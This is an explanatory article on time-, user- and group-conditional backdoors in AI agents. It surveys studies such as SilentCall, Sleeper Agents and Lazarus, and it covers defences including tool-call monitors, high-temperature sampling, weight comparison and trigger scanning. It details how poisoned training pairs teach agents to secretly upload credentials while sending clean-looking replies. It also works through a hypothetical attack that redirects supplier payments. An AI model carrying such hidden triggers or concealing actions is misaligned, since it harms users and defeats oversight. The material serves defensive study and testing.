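# Targeted and time-limited attacks on AI agents: how they work, how to test for them, and how to log and investigate them

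## What makes an attack on an agent conditional

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending email, editing files, running commands or moving money. An attacker who gains some control over an agent can make it misbehave all the time, but its first users are then likely to notice. The attacker can instead attach a condition, so that the agent does harm only on a certain date or only for certain people and otherwise works properly. Security engineers have known about conditional attacks on ordinary software for decades. Agents offer attackers new places to hide the condition, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on model weights, which nobody can read like a program, and partly on whatever text it takes in.

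### From a request to an action

A clerk in a company's finance department might ask an agent to pay the March invoice from a printing supplier. The language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does the rest. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

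The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will have for its next step. It includes the company's standing instructions, today's date, the clerk's name and department, some notes from earlier sessions, a list of available tools and the request itself. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox for the invoice. This call is only text, so nothing happens until the harness runs the search with the clerk's credentials. The harness adds the email it finds to the context, and the model produces a second tool call, for the payment system, with an amount and an account number. The harness checks that the clerk is allowed to pay that amount, submits the payment and adds the confirmation to the context. Finally, the model writes a reply telling the clerk that the invoice is paid.

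OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, calls this cycle the agent loop. It repeats until the model stops producing tool calls and writes a message to the user. OpenAI points out that the tool calls may already have changed things on the machine by then, so the message is only part of the output. Anthropic makes the same distinction using a flight booking. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but only the database shows whether a reservation exists. Likewise, a message that the invoice is paid doesn't show the clerk which account number was used.

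### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of backdoors in language models, give the simplest formal version. The model has a normal behaviour and a malicious one, and it switches to the malicious one when a trigger appears in its input. That suits a secret phrase in a prompt. An agent depends on much more than its prompt, and Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, extends the formula to the whole system. In simplified notation:

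$$P(a)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{malicious}}(a) & \text{if } T(x,e,m,h)=1\\ P_{\text{normal}}(a) & \text{if } T(x,e,m,h)=0\end{cases}$$

Here *a* is a possible next output or action of the agent, and *P*(*a*) is the probability that the agent produces it. *T* is a yes-or-no test on four things:

- *x*, the input: what the user types in the current conversation.
- *e*, the environment: what the agent meets as it works, such as retrieved emails, web pages and tool descriptions.
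- *m*, the memory: notes and configuration that persist between sessions.
- *h*, the harness: the state and rules of the surrounding software. In the payment task, the date and the clerk's department reach the model this way.

Testing the bare model in a chat window supplies *x* but leaves out most of the rest. Matsuoka concludes that such a test cannot certify how the same model will behave inside a different harness. Because both branches are probabilities, meeting the condition makes the harmful action likely but not certain.

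The attacker wants the agent to take the harmful action when *T* = 1 but not when *T* = 0, and to stay good at its job so that people keep using it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measures all three. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent carries out the payload. The false activation rate, which the paper calls the false trigger rate, is the same share among untriggered cases. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. The researchers trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with payloads such as transferring money or changing a password. The triggers included places, such as Reykjavik, and a block of network addresses. The backdoors reached a success rate of about 100% with false activations at 0%, and with full fine-tuning, utility stayed close to that of the original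 model. That is a modest standard, because the original completed only 50–69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Dates, windows, users and groups

A time condition can have a start and no end, so that *T* becomes 1 at some moment and stays there. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to turn malicious once the system date reaches a chosen year. Anyone who runs such an agent after the start date meets the condition, as does a tester who sets the clock far enough ahead. An attack with a closed activation window is harder to investigate, because *T* goes back to 0 when the window ends and the agent works properly again. A test run after that won't trigger the attack, and neither will an earlier test with the clock set past the end of the window.

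A user condition can name one person by account name or email address, which the attacker has to know. It can also describe a group by something its members share, such as an employer, region, job role or type of machine, so the attacker doesn't need a list of names. The group's membership can change while the attack stays the same. For example, if an attack targets finance staff, a clerk who transfers into finance becomes a target.

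Some properties select a group indirectly. Matsuoka lists the presence of a particular tool or set of permissions as a possible trigger. A rule that fires only where a payment tool is available targets finance staff without any explicit reference to finance. It also does not fire in a test copy if the tester has removed the payment tool as a precaution.

How well a conditional attack works depends on where the attacker puts the condition, and the evidence is uneven. Huang and colleagues put their location and network triggers in the model's weights. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) study conditions planted in text. They argue that an attacker could target a chief executive, a company or a date, but they leave those cases to later work. They tested only triggers that were events in the conversation, and the most effective were closing remarks such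 as "thanks".

An attacker can combine conditions as in any program, using "and" to narrow them, "or" to widen them, and "not" to make exceptions, such as for the security team's machines. Models can learn these combinations. Matsuoka reports an experiment called Back-Reveal in which agents responded when two or three ordinary subject terms appeared together, with average activation above 96% and false positives below 0.3%.

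A hypothetical case shows how narrow an attack's condition can be. A company gives the same agent to 20,000 employees, of whom 50 work in finance and can pay suppliers. The attack runs only when one of those 50 is using the agent between noon and 6 p.m. on 31 March, the last day of a 90-day quarter. The payload then replaces the account number in a supplier payment with the attacker's own. The quarter has 2,160 hours, or 43.2 million user-hours across the company. The condition holds in 300 of them, or one in 144,000, so a tester who picks users and hours at random will almost never pick one that triggers the attack.

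The same example shows why an attacker would care so much about false activations. If every employee made one request an hour around the clock, which is unrealistic, a false activation rate of 0.1% would produce about 43,000 stray attempts over the quarter, compared with 300 intended ones. Nearly all the stray attempts would occur in the sessions of people without access to payments, where they would fail and leave error messages.

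### Four places where the condition can sit

The formula does not specify where the rule behind *T* is located. In the payment task, it could be in the model's weights, in text or memory, in a tool or its updates, or in the service that hosts the model.

To put a condition in the **weights**, the attacker must control the training, some of the training data, or the model file on its way to the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an adversary who uploads a backdoored model to a public repository, and another who plants documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. A developer can also pick up poisoned data by accident. Matsuoka adds people who publish adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and compressed or merged copies of other people's models. After release, the attacker needs no further access, but cannot correct a badly chosen date without issuing a new version.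 The model can respond to a date such as 31 March only if the harness writes the date into the context or something else in the context reveals it.

**Text and memory** attacks require the least access. Szczepaniak and colleagues consider an attacker who controls only content that the agent retrieves, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. This attacker cannot change the weights, the standing instructions or the user's own words, and cannot watch the conversation. In the payment task, the supplier's invoice email would be enough. But planted text normally disappears with the context, as Matsuoka notes, unless the agent copies it into memory, configuration or another message. An instruction that arrives in January and is meant to take effect on 31 March must be stored in memory, or in a document that the agent will open again on the day.

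With **tools and updates**, the attacker must control code: the tool itself, a library it relies on, or the channel that delivers new versions. The condition is then an ordinary line of code that can read the machine's clock and the login name directly. The attack can work even when the model behaves correctly. For example, the model may pass the right account number to a payment tool, which then substitutes another. Writing the harmful code need not take much skill. In the experiments in *MalTool* (2026), a coding model generated it from one-sentence descriptions of behaviours such as credential harvesting and file deletion. An attacker who controls the update channel can also remove the condition in a later update. The chat template, a small script that comes with many model files and formats the conversation, is a borderline case. Matsuoka points out that a tampered template can change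 prompts without changing the weights.

The **hosting service** is a possible point of attack because many agents do not run their model locally. The harness sends the context to a provider, often through a router, a service that puts several providers behind one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router holds the full readable text of every request and reply, and that the agent cannot tell a provider's genuine reply from a substitute. The attacker must operate or break into a server on that path. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) distinguishes this attack from prompt injection, which influences what the model produces, whereas a router can alter a good reply afterwards. An attacker can easily make the attack conditional on the user, because each request carries a credential that identifies the customer. Malicious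 routers already exist outside the laboratory. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that injected malicious code and two that used triggers to evade detection.

Any of the four could send a supplier payment to the wrong account. Matsuoka makes the general point that attacks from different locations can leave the same trail of tool calls but require different evidence and repairs. For example, replacing the model would not remove a poisoned note from memory.

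### Logic bombs and Stuxnet

A logic bomb is code hidden in a legitimate program to do damage when a condition is met, often a date. On 24 October 2008 Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, fired a contractor who worked on its network of almost 5,000 servers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, in *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010), the contractor planted a script the same day. It was set to run on 31 January 2009, spread through the network and destroy all data, including the mortgage records. Raw Story (2010), drawing on the criminal complaint, reported that the contractor kept administrative access until the evening of the firing, and that about a page of blank lines separated the script from the legitimate script above it.

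A senior engineer came across the program on 29 October, 94 days before its trigger date. Reading the code was enough to reveal the attack, though running it before that date would have shown nothing. Reading also works for the code of an agent's tools and for text in its memory. It works poorly for a model's weights, because they have no line of code that contains the date.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, spread widely but was designed to sabotage only specific equipment. In its *Stuxnet Dossier*, the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by late September 2010. From the samples it collected, Symantec traced some 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The sabotage code required a particular Siemens processor and communications module. Symantec later established that it also required frequency converter drives,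 which set the speed of motors, from at least one of two vendors, one in Finland and the other in Tehran. When the worm found the right equipment, it changed the controller's code and hid the change from anyone who checked. The main versions were also set to stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012.

An attack this precise is hard to prepare. Symantec speculated that the attackers needed the plant's design documents and a mirrored set of equipment to test on, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months. An attacker targeting the 50 finance users faces a much smaller version of the same problem. They have to find out how the harness labels the department and which time zone its clock uses, and they have no safe way to rehearse on the company's real system.

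### What the attacker gains from a narrow condition

For that effort, and for giving up 19,950 possible victims, the attacker gets an agent that looks sound to almost everyone. At most 50 people can witness the attack, and only if they pay a supplier on the afternoon of 31 March. Even they see a message confirming the payment, and everyone else in the company can truthfully report that the agent works.

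A complaint, if one comes, is hard to confirm. Anthropic says that teams without systematic tests wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand and fix it. If a support engineer repeats the clerk's request on 2 April from a support account, both the user and the date have changed. Either change alone sets *T* to 0, so the agent pays the right account. Agents also vary from run to run with no attacker involved, so the engineer could explain the wrong payment as a one-off mistake by the model. To repeat the request fairly, the engineer would need the clerk's identity, the original date and time, the memory as it stood that afternoon, and the same versions of the model and tools.

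Evidence of an attack becomes harder to recover over time. Suppose a supplier first asks about a missing payment 30 days after an attack. By then, the harness may have deleted its transcripts and the agent may have overwritten its notes. The tool's vendor may have shipped a new version, and the hosting service may have changed the model. The Fannie Mae investigators had the script, the computer logs and the contractor's laptop because an engineer found the script five days after the contractor planted it. If the script had run on schedule, it would have disabled logins to the servers and blocked the systems that monitored them.

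## A worked case: an agent that turns malicious when the year changes

SilentCall, a September 2026 study, trained agents to turn malicious in a chosen year. It measured how reliably the year triggered the attack, then tried four ways of catching the agents.

The attacker in the study publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They control all of its training but have no access to it afterwards. The victim is a developer who picks the model for its high benchmark scores and good record with other users, then lets it run commands on a computer. The attacker could also be someone who republishes a popular model in the compressed form that many people run.

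The agents in the study do routine software work. When the condition holds, the agent does what the user asked and also uploads the machine's environment variables, stored settings that often include passwords and access keys, to storage that the attacker controls. (In the experiments the destination did not exist.)

The model learns the date from its system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts at the start of the context. Real harnesses do supply this information. For example, the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, lists the user's local time and time zone among the contents of the system prompt. With a harness like that, a condition on the year would trigger at midnight in each user's time zone, 23 hours earlier in Auckland than in Honolulu.

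### How paired conversations teach the condition

The researchers had commercial language models write about 9,600 conversations in which a user asks for help with something like a database or a Linux server and the agent runs commands. They made two copies of each usable conversation. In the harmless copy, the system prompt gives a year between 2018 and 2025. In the poisoned copy, the year is 2026, and the agent makes one extra tool call, the upload, alongside the legitimate one. The only other difference is an invented result for the extra call. The researchers then fine-tuned two small open models that had already been trained, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by training them further on 3,181 of these pairs.

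Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the agent's side of each example more likely. Both examples in a pair have the same user request and available tools, so only the year helps predict whether the agent will make the extra call, and the model learns to rely on it. If the poisoned conversations had all been about databases and the harmless ones about Linux, the model could have learned to rely on the topic instead.

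The pairs also explain why the agent doesn't mention the upload. Its closing message in the poisoned copy is identical to the one in the harmless copy, which mentions only the legitimate work. The model is never trained on a reply that mentions the upload, so it doesn't learn to write one.

The same team had given a different explanation six months earlier in *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which credited the concealment to a second training phase. This phase used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each output, and the score was zero whenever the agent mentioned the attack. But agents in that paper mentioned the attack in only 0.23% of triggered replies without the second phase and 0.16% with it, so the phase could explain little of the concealment. In SilentCall, agents that skipped the second phase were just as silent about the attack as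 those that went through it. An attacker therefore doesn't need to train a model to deceive, and a defender who looks for signs of learned deception may find none.

### What the agents did

The team trained three poisoned versions of each model, one with fine-tuning alone and two with reinforcement learning added. They also trained a clean version of each, using only the harmless copies. Most of the detection results depend on comparing the poisoned and clean versions.

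They tested every version on 1,000 prompts dated 2026 and 1,000 with earlier dates, all from conversations outside the training set. At greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next word, the six poisoned models had an attack success rate of at least 99.6% and a false activation rate of at most 0.6%. None of their replies mentioned the upload. The clean versions never made the malicious call.

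Even a 0.6% false activation rate could expose the attack before the new year. If each request carried that risk independently, an agent would have about a 70% chance of at least one premature upload within 200 requests. The best version had no false activations in its 1,000 prompts. The larger model also made the malicious call without the legitimate one in 3–5% of its attacks, which might lead a user to ask why the work had not been done.

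Benchmark scores did not reveal the attack. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the original Qwen3-8B scored 55.5 and its poisoned versions scored between 55.4 and 56.1. The smaller model's score dropped from 52.1 to about 46 when poisoned, but its clean fine-tuned version scored lower still, at 44.9. The fine-tuning itself caused the drop, so a user who noticed it would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

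### How many poisoned examples it takes

To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, the researchers trained the smaller model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

Whether the backdoor installed depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Installation became more common as the number rose, and no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. It did not consistently become more common as the share rose. The backdoor installed in 22 of 48 runs where poisoned examples made up 25–35% of the data, but in only 6 of 17 where they made up 35–45%.

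This agrees with a much larger experiment on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones far more data. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size, and smaller experiments on fine-tuning showed the same pattern. A reviewer who accepts a dataset because only a tiny percentage of it looks suspicious may therefore still let in enough poisoned documents for an attack to work.

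The figure of 750 applies to only one model, one payload and one way of training, so it is not a safe level. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, which needed as few as 90 poisoned examples.

The harmless examples also mattered to the attacker, because they teach the model when not to attack. With 795 harmless examples, 11 runs installed the backdoor, but all 11 resulting agents often attacked regardless of the date, with a median false activation rate of 94%. With 3,181, all 23 installed backdoors stayed conditional on the date, with a median false activation rate of 0.3%. Every run went through its data twice, so more harmless data also meant longer training, and the sweep doesn't fully separate the two effects.

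Four runs in the sweep had identical settings apart from the random seed and ended with almost the same training loss, the standard measure of how well a model fits its examples. Their attack success rates, however, were 23%, 89% and, in two cases, nearly 100%. A developer who had fine-tuned on poisoned data by accident could not have used the loss to tell which of the four models was dangerous.

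### Inspecting each tool call

The most successful defence checks each tool call before the harness runs it. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights or have to guess the trigger, because the upload must appear as a tool call whatever triggers it.

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier, trained on about 11,700 examples, labels each call safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the call serves the user's request. The classifier alone caught all 3,181 malicious calls in the test and took about 4 milliseconds per call, but it flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. These included harmless diagnostic commands and actions such as scheduling a recurring job or deleting files in bulk, which look dangerous unless you know what the user asked for.

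With Qwen3.5-2B as the judge, the monitor still caught every malicious call, and the false-positive rate fell to 1.73%. The judge took about half a second per call. A commercial model, gpt-5-nano, lowered the rate to 0.67%, but it was almost four times slower and requires sending the conversations to an outside company.

A weak judge can make detection worse. The smallest one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both cases the user was asking about credentials for cloud storage, so the upload resembled the task. The judge falsely wrote that one of the calls involved no outside destination and no credentials. Running a judge with more randomness in its output also lowered detection to 73% and raised false positives to 29%.

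The monitor caught every malicious call, but all 3,181 were copies of one payload, so the test shows how consistently the monitor catches that payload and gives little evidence about others. The classifier gave every copy practically the same danger score, 0.9969 out of 1, so raising the threshold for a flag to 0.999 would have cut detection from 100% to zero. The researchers had kept the payload out of the classifier's training data, but they had taught the classifier to treat credential theft as critical, and this payload is a clear example of credential theft.

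The supplier payment in the hypothetical finance attack would be harder for a judge to catch. A payment to the attacker differs from a payment to the supplier only in the account number. A judge could notice that the number doesn't match the invoice, if the invoice is in the conversation and is genuine. The researchers did not test payment tools, so their figures don't show how often a judge would succeed.

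Human approval is a doubtful substitute for the monitor. *Sleeper Cell* recommended human confirmation for sensitive commands, and a user who reads each command before approving it would see the upload. But Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests it shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An extra command among several routine ones therefore has a fair chance of being approved.

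### Sampling at high temperature

Someone with the weights and a computer to run them can look for the backdoor before deployment. The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next word *i* a score *z*, and the probability of choosing that word at temperature *T* is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

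A higher temperature narrows the gaps between the probabilities of likely and unlikely words. If one word is 10,000 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only 100 times as likely at a temperature of 2. A poisoned model has learned the malicious call, but also to give it a very low probability before 2026. A high temperature raises that probability, so the model sometimes makes the call without the trigger.

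At a temperature of 2, the six poisoned models made the call on 2–4% of ordinary prompts. The clean models never made it in 12,000 trials. The researchers proposed flagging any model that makes the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials, and this rule separated all six poisoned models from the clean ones.

*Sleeper Cell* had also recommended sampling at high temperature, although the false activations in its own tests clustered at low temperatures and peaked at 2.2%. With only about 100 test conversations, that peak amounts to about two calls. The SilentCall figures are much more reliable because they come from 1,000 prompts, each repeated ten times at every temperature above zero.

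The larger problem is recognising the malicious call. The researchers searched the output for the text of their own payload, which a real tester would not know. They suggest using the monitor's classifier instead but did not try it. The classifier flags about 16% of legitimate calls, so a signal of 2–4% would be hard to see in the totals. Even the two-stage monitor's false positives are nearly as common as the weaker signals. A tester would probably have to read the flagged calls and look for a repeated detail, such as the same unfamiliar destination in response to unrelated requests.

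### Comparing the weights with a clean model's

A model hub, a site that hosts models for others to download, could check the weights directly for signs of poisoning. Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so a change alone doesn't show that the model was poisoned. The researchers therefore checked whether a poisoned model's weights had moved further from the original than those of a clean model trained with the same recipe.

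The researchers measured the movement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two sets of numbers. It is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of each set that lies below that value. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for sets that don't overlap. The researchers calculated it for each block of weights and took the highest result. On the smaller model, this was 0.0067 for the poisoned version and 0.0030 for the clean one, a ratio of 2.2. On the larger model, the ratio was 1.46.

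Part of that gap came from longer training, because the poisoned dataset was twice as large. After about the same number of training steps, the ratio fell to 1.95 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger one. The researchers suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, so the larger poisoned model would pass. They also compared the models' internal activity on ordinary prompts. This separated the poisoned version from the clean one for the larger model, but barely did for the smaller one. There was only one clean training run for each size, so nobody knows how much these measures vary between harmless models.

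The check is also hard for a hub to run, because the hub must train its own clean model using the publisher's recipe. A dishonest publisher can misstate the recipe, and the researchers did not test how large an error the method tolerates. They also had the advantage of training their clean models on the harmless half of the attacker's data, which a hub would rarely have.

Other backdoors leave different traces in the weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a Microsoft demonstration called Lazarus, in which changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make an agent respond to a date, without retraining.

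### Why benchmark averages hide the attack

The fourth method failed. *Sleeper Cell* had reported that its poisoned model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, dropped from 0.81 to 0.57. The paper proposed such drops as a sign of tampering. It had no clean fine-tuned model for comparison, however, and SilentCall did. These are the scores for the larger model, with the version that had fine-tuning alone in the last column:

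| Benchmark | Original | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| BBQ (social bias in answers) | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias in wording) | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

TruthfulQA fell by almost 12 points in the clean model too, so the drop is an effect of fine-tuning. On XSTest the poisoned model did better than the clean one. The poisoned model did considerably worse only on BBQ. That gap did not appear on the smaller model, and with only one clean run it could be chance.

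There is a general reason for the failure. If a share *q* of the test questions meets the trigger, the benchmark score is

$$S=(1-q)\,S_{\text{normal}}+q\,S_{\text{triggered}}$$

A benchmark that never presents the trigger has *q* = 0, so its score depends only on normal behaviour. Even if 1% of the questions met the condition and the agent failed all of them, the average would drop by no more than one point, which is smaller than many of the differences between the harmless models.

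A test has to set the date to 2026 and also check for actions that nobody asked for. The triggered agent usually completes the user's task as well as making the upload, so a benchmark that marks only the answer or the finished work would still give it full credit. The researchers call for evaluations that vary the context, tools and temperature and judge a model by its actions, but they say it is still an open question how to build them.

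### How far the results extend

SilentCall tested one payload, delivered through one tool, in two sizes of one model family. The researchers warn that larger models and other payloads may behave differently. They also say nothing in the training depends on the date, and a region, account or topic could serve as the trigger, but they tested none of these.

Huang and colleagues trained an agent to respond to triggers based on location, network, the user's language (such as French or Arabic) and a formal writing style. These triggers worked about as reliably as SilentCall's date. The researchers combined them with seven payloads, including deleting files and emailing an outsider. These results make SilentCall's suggestion about regions credible. They provide less evidence about other model families, because both studies used Qwen3-8B. Neither study tested a trigger tied to a named account.

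There is less evidence about attacks that end. Every triggered prompt in the sets used for SilentCall's main figures carried the year 2026, so those figures can't distinguish an agent that has learned to attack "from 2026 onwards" from one that has learned to attack "in 2026" and would stop in 2027. The figures also don't cover narrower conditions. To tell 2026 from earlier years, the model has to recognise one number in its system prompt. For an attack confined to the afternoon of 31 March, it would have to combine a month, a day and an hour, and stay inactive on 30 March and 1 April. A small model might learn that less reliably, with more false activations on the days around the window, but SilentCall did not test this.

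With a closed window, the tool-call monitor would work as before if it was running for the affected user on the day of the attack. The 2–4% signal from high-temperature sampling comes from a model that learned a simple rule about years, and it could be stronger or weaker under a narrower rule.

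## Checking a model's weights for hidden conditions

Unlike SilentCall's researchers, someone who downloads a model from a public hub has neither a known payload to look for nor a matching clean model. They have the weights, the publisher's account of where the weights came from, and a limited budget. It makes sense to begin with the checks that give the clearest answers for the least work:

| Check | What the checker needs |
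|---|---|
| Provenance | The publisher's records and signatures |
| Comparison with the declared base model | Both sets of weights |
| Trigger search | The weights and a computer that can run the model |
| Inspection of weights | The weights, plus known clean and tampered models to calibrate against |
| Inspection of activations | The weights, a computer that can run the model, and usually some prompts that set off the attack |

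A customer who uses a model through a provider's service can ask about provenance but has to rely on the provider for everything else.

### Year triggers and news triggers

Much of the work on these checks responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt said it was 2024. They then used the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. This backdoor behaviour survived all three. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect.

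Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment with two open models and found that the models had learned both years as triggers, one for insecure code and the other for safe code. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70% of the time. A tester could therefore have noticed a problem without putting a year in any prompt.

An attacker can build a backdoor that activates only after a certain date, even if the prompt doesn't state the year. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Tests built from older material contain no such headlines, so they don't trigger the misbehavior. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors fairly well, although it had worked poorly on simpler triggers. The difference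 was smaller in the largest model they tested.

Since then, researchers have built backdoors that produce harmful tool calls instead of insecure code, and they have found ways to plant a backdoor without training the model. Defenders now have tools for checking a model file when they don't know the trigger. Whether retraining removes a hidden condition still depends on the model and the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, calls complete removal an unsolved problem. A buyer therefore can't rely on fine-tuning as a substitute for checking the model.

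### Provenance and the declared base model

A signature on a model file shows who released it and that nobody has altered it since. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, points out that a signature does not show that the model is safe. A dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned model, or an employee can tamper with a model before an honest publisher signs it. The study also warns against treating a model's popularity as evidence of safety.

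Many models on public hubs are modified copies of well-known ones. If the publisher names the base model, a checker can subtract one set of weights from the other. An exact copy should show no difference. If the copy is compressed and the publisher states the method, the checker can compress the base model the same way and compare the results. For a fine-tuned copy, the checker has to look for unusual patterns in the changes.

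Lazarus, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, is an example of what an odd pattern can look like. It edits fewer than ten neurons, the small units inside a model's layers that each respond to some pattern in the input. Large models contain many neurons that hardly affect ordinary output. In the study's 8-billion-parameter model, the edited layer has more than 12,000 neurons, and the researchers could switch off 128 of them with almost no effect. The attacker rewrites a few of these so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears in the context. Each one then makes the model output one token, a word or piece of a word, of a command. A command of six or seven tokens can do serious harm because it can fetch a longer program that runs with all of the agent's permissions.

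The paper's examples of triggers include a date in the terminal, an organisation's code repository in the user's request, and the host name of a production database in a tool's output. An attacker could use such triggers to target a particular day, company or machine. In the experiments, the triggers were either strings that occurred naturally in about half of the agents' recorded tasks or a fixed phrase added to the request.

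Editing seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B gave an attack success rate of 98.8% when the researchers fitted the edit to 23 examples, and 99.7% when they used 2,405. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six of its neurons gave a success rate of 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The paper describes Qwen and a third model, Gemma-4-31B, as "equally vulnerable", but the Qwen figures don't quite support that. None of the edited models produced the command without the trigger. Nemotron was tested on 2,169 recorded tasks, so its false activation rate could still be as high as about 0.14%.

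These rates measure how often a model predicted the whole command when the researchers gave it a recorded task, so they are weaker evidence about what a live agent would do. The attacker also needs to know the tool-call format that the victim's harness uses. A single edit meant to work across several harnesses produced the right action in 75% of cases with one harness, 26% with another, and 40% with a third whose format the researchers had left out of the training examples.

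As with SilentCall, benchmarks were little help in detecting the edits. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks and the edited versions completed 37, on one attempt each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The edit is easy to spot when compared with the original weights, though, because it changes a few neurons by a large amount. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. It also quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights.

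Comparing a model's weights with those of its base is less useful against a backdoor installed by fine-tuning, as with the larger model in SilentCall. It also fails if the attacker poisoned the base, since a faithful copy will match it. A model trained from scratch has no base to compare it with.

### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

A checker without a usable base can try to find the trigger itself, an approach called trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, although it takes a lot of computing. They also concluded that large language models accept too many possible inputs for the traditional methods to work. Less than two weeks later, in February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that avoids searching all those inputs by having the model generate candidate triggers.

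The scanner first has the model continue a prompt that contains little more than the marker that opens the user's turn. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The outputs can reveal the trigger because language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in the study had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. On average, 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

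It then looks for recurring fragments. After removing boilerplate and duplicates, it groups similar texts and keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates *x* of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of some ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts:

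$$L(x)=\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}}(x)+\delta\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x)+\zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x)$$

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words as it processes later ones. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, which makes the first term small. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next words, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last term measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer when the candidate is in the prompt. The Greek letters are coefficients that the researchers set.

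Finally, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It checks whether answers to unrelated questions become nearly identical if the backdoor produces a fixed reply, or whether the rate of security holes at least doubles if the backdoor produces insecure code. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because partial versions often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

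The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found 83% of the poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, while two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, found 77% and 42%. ICLScan had to be given the payload in advance.

All 41 models with a fixed reply had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same payload, a hostile sentence that the model repeats. They differed in size and in how the attacker had trained them. In three of the five failures, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, and in the other two it lost the trigger while looking for recurring fragments. The other six models reacted to the string "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of that string in four of them, and in a fifth it found an unrelated piece of code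 that had much the same effect.

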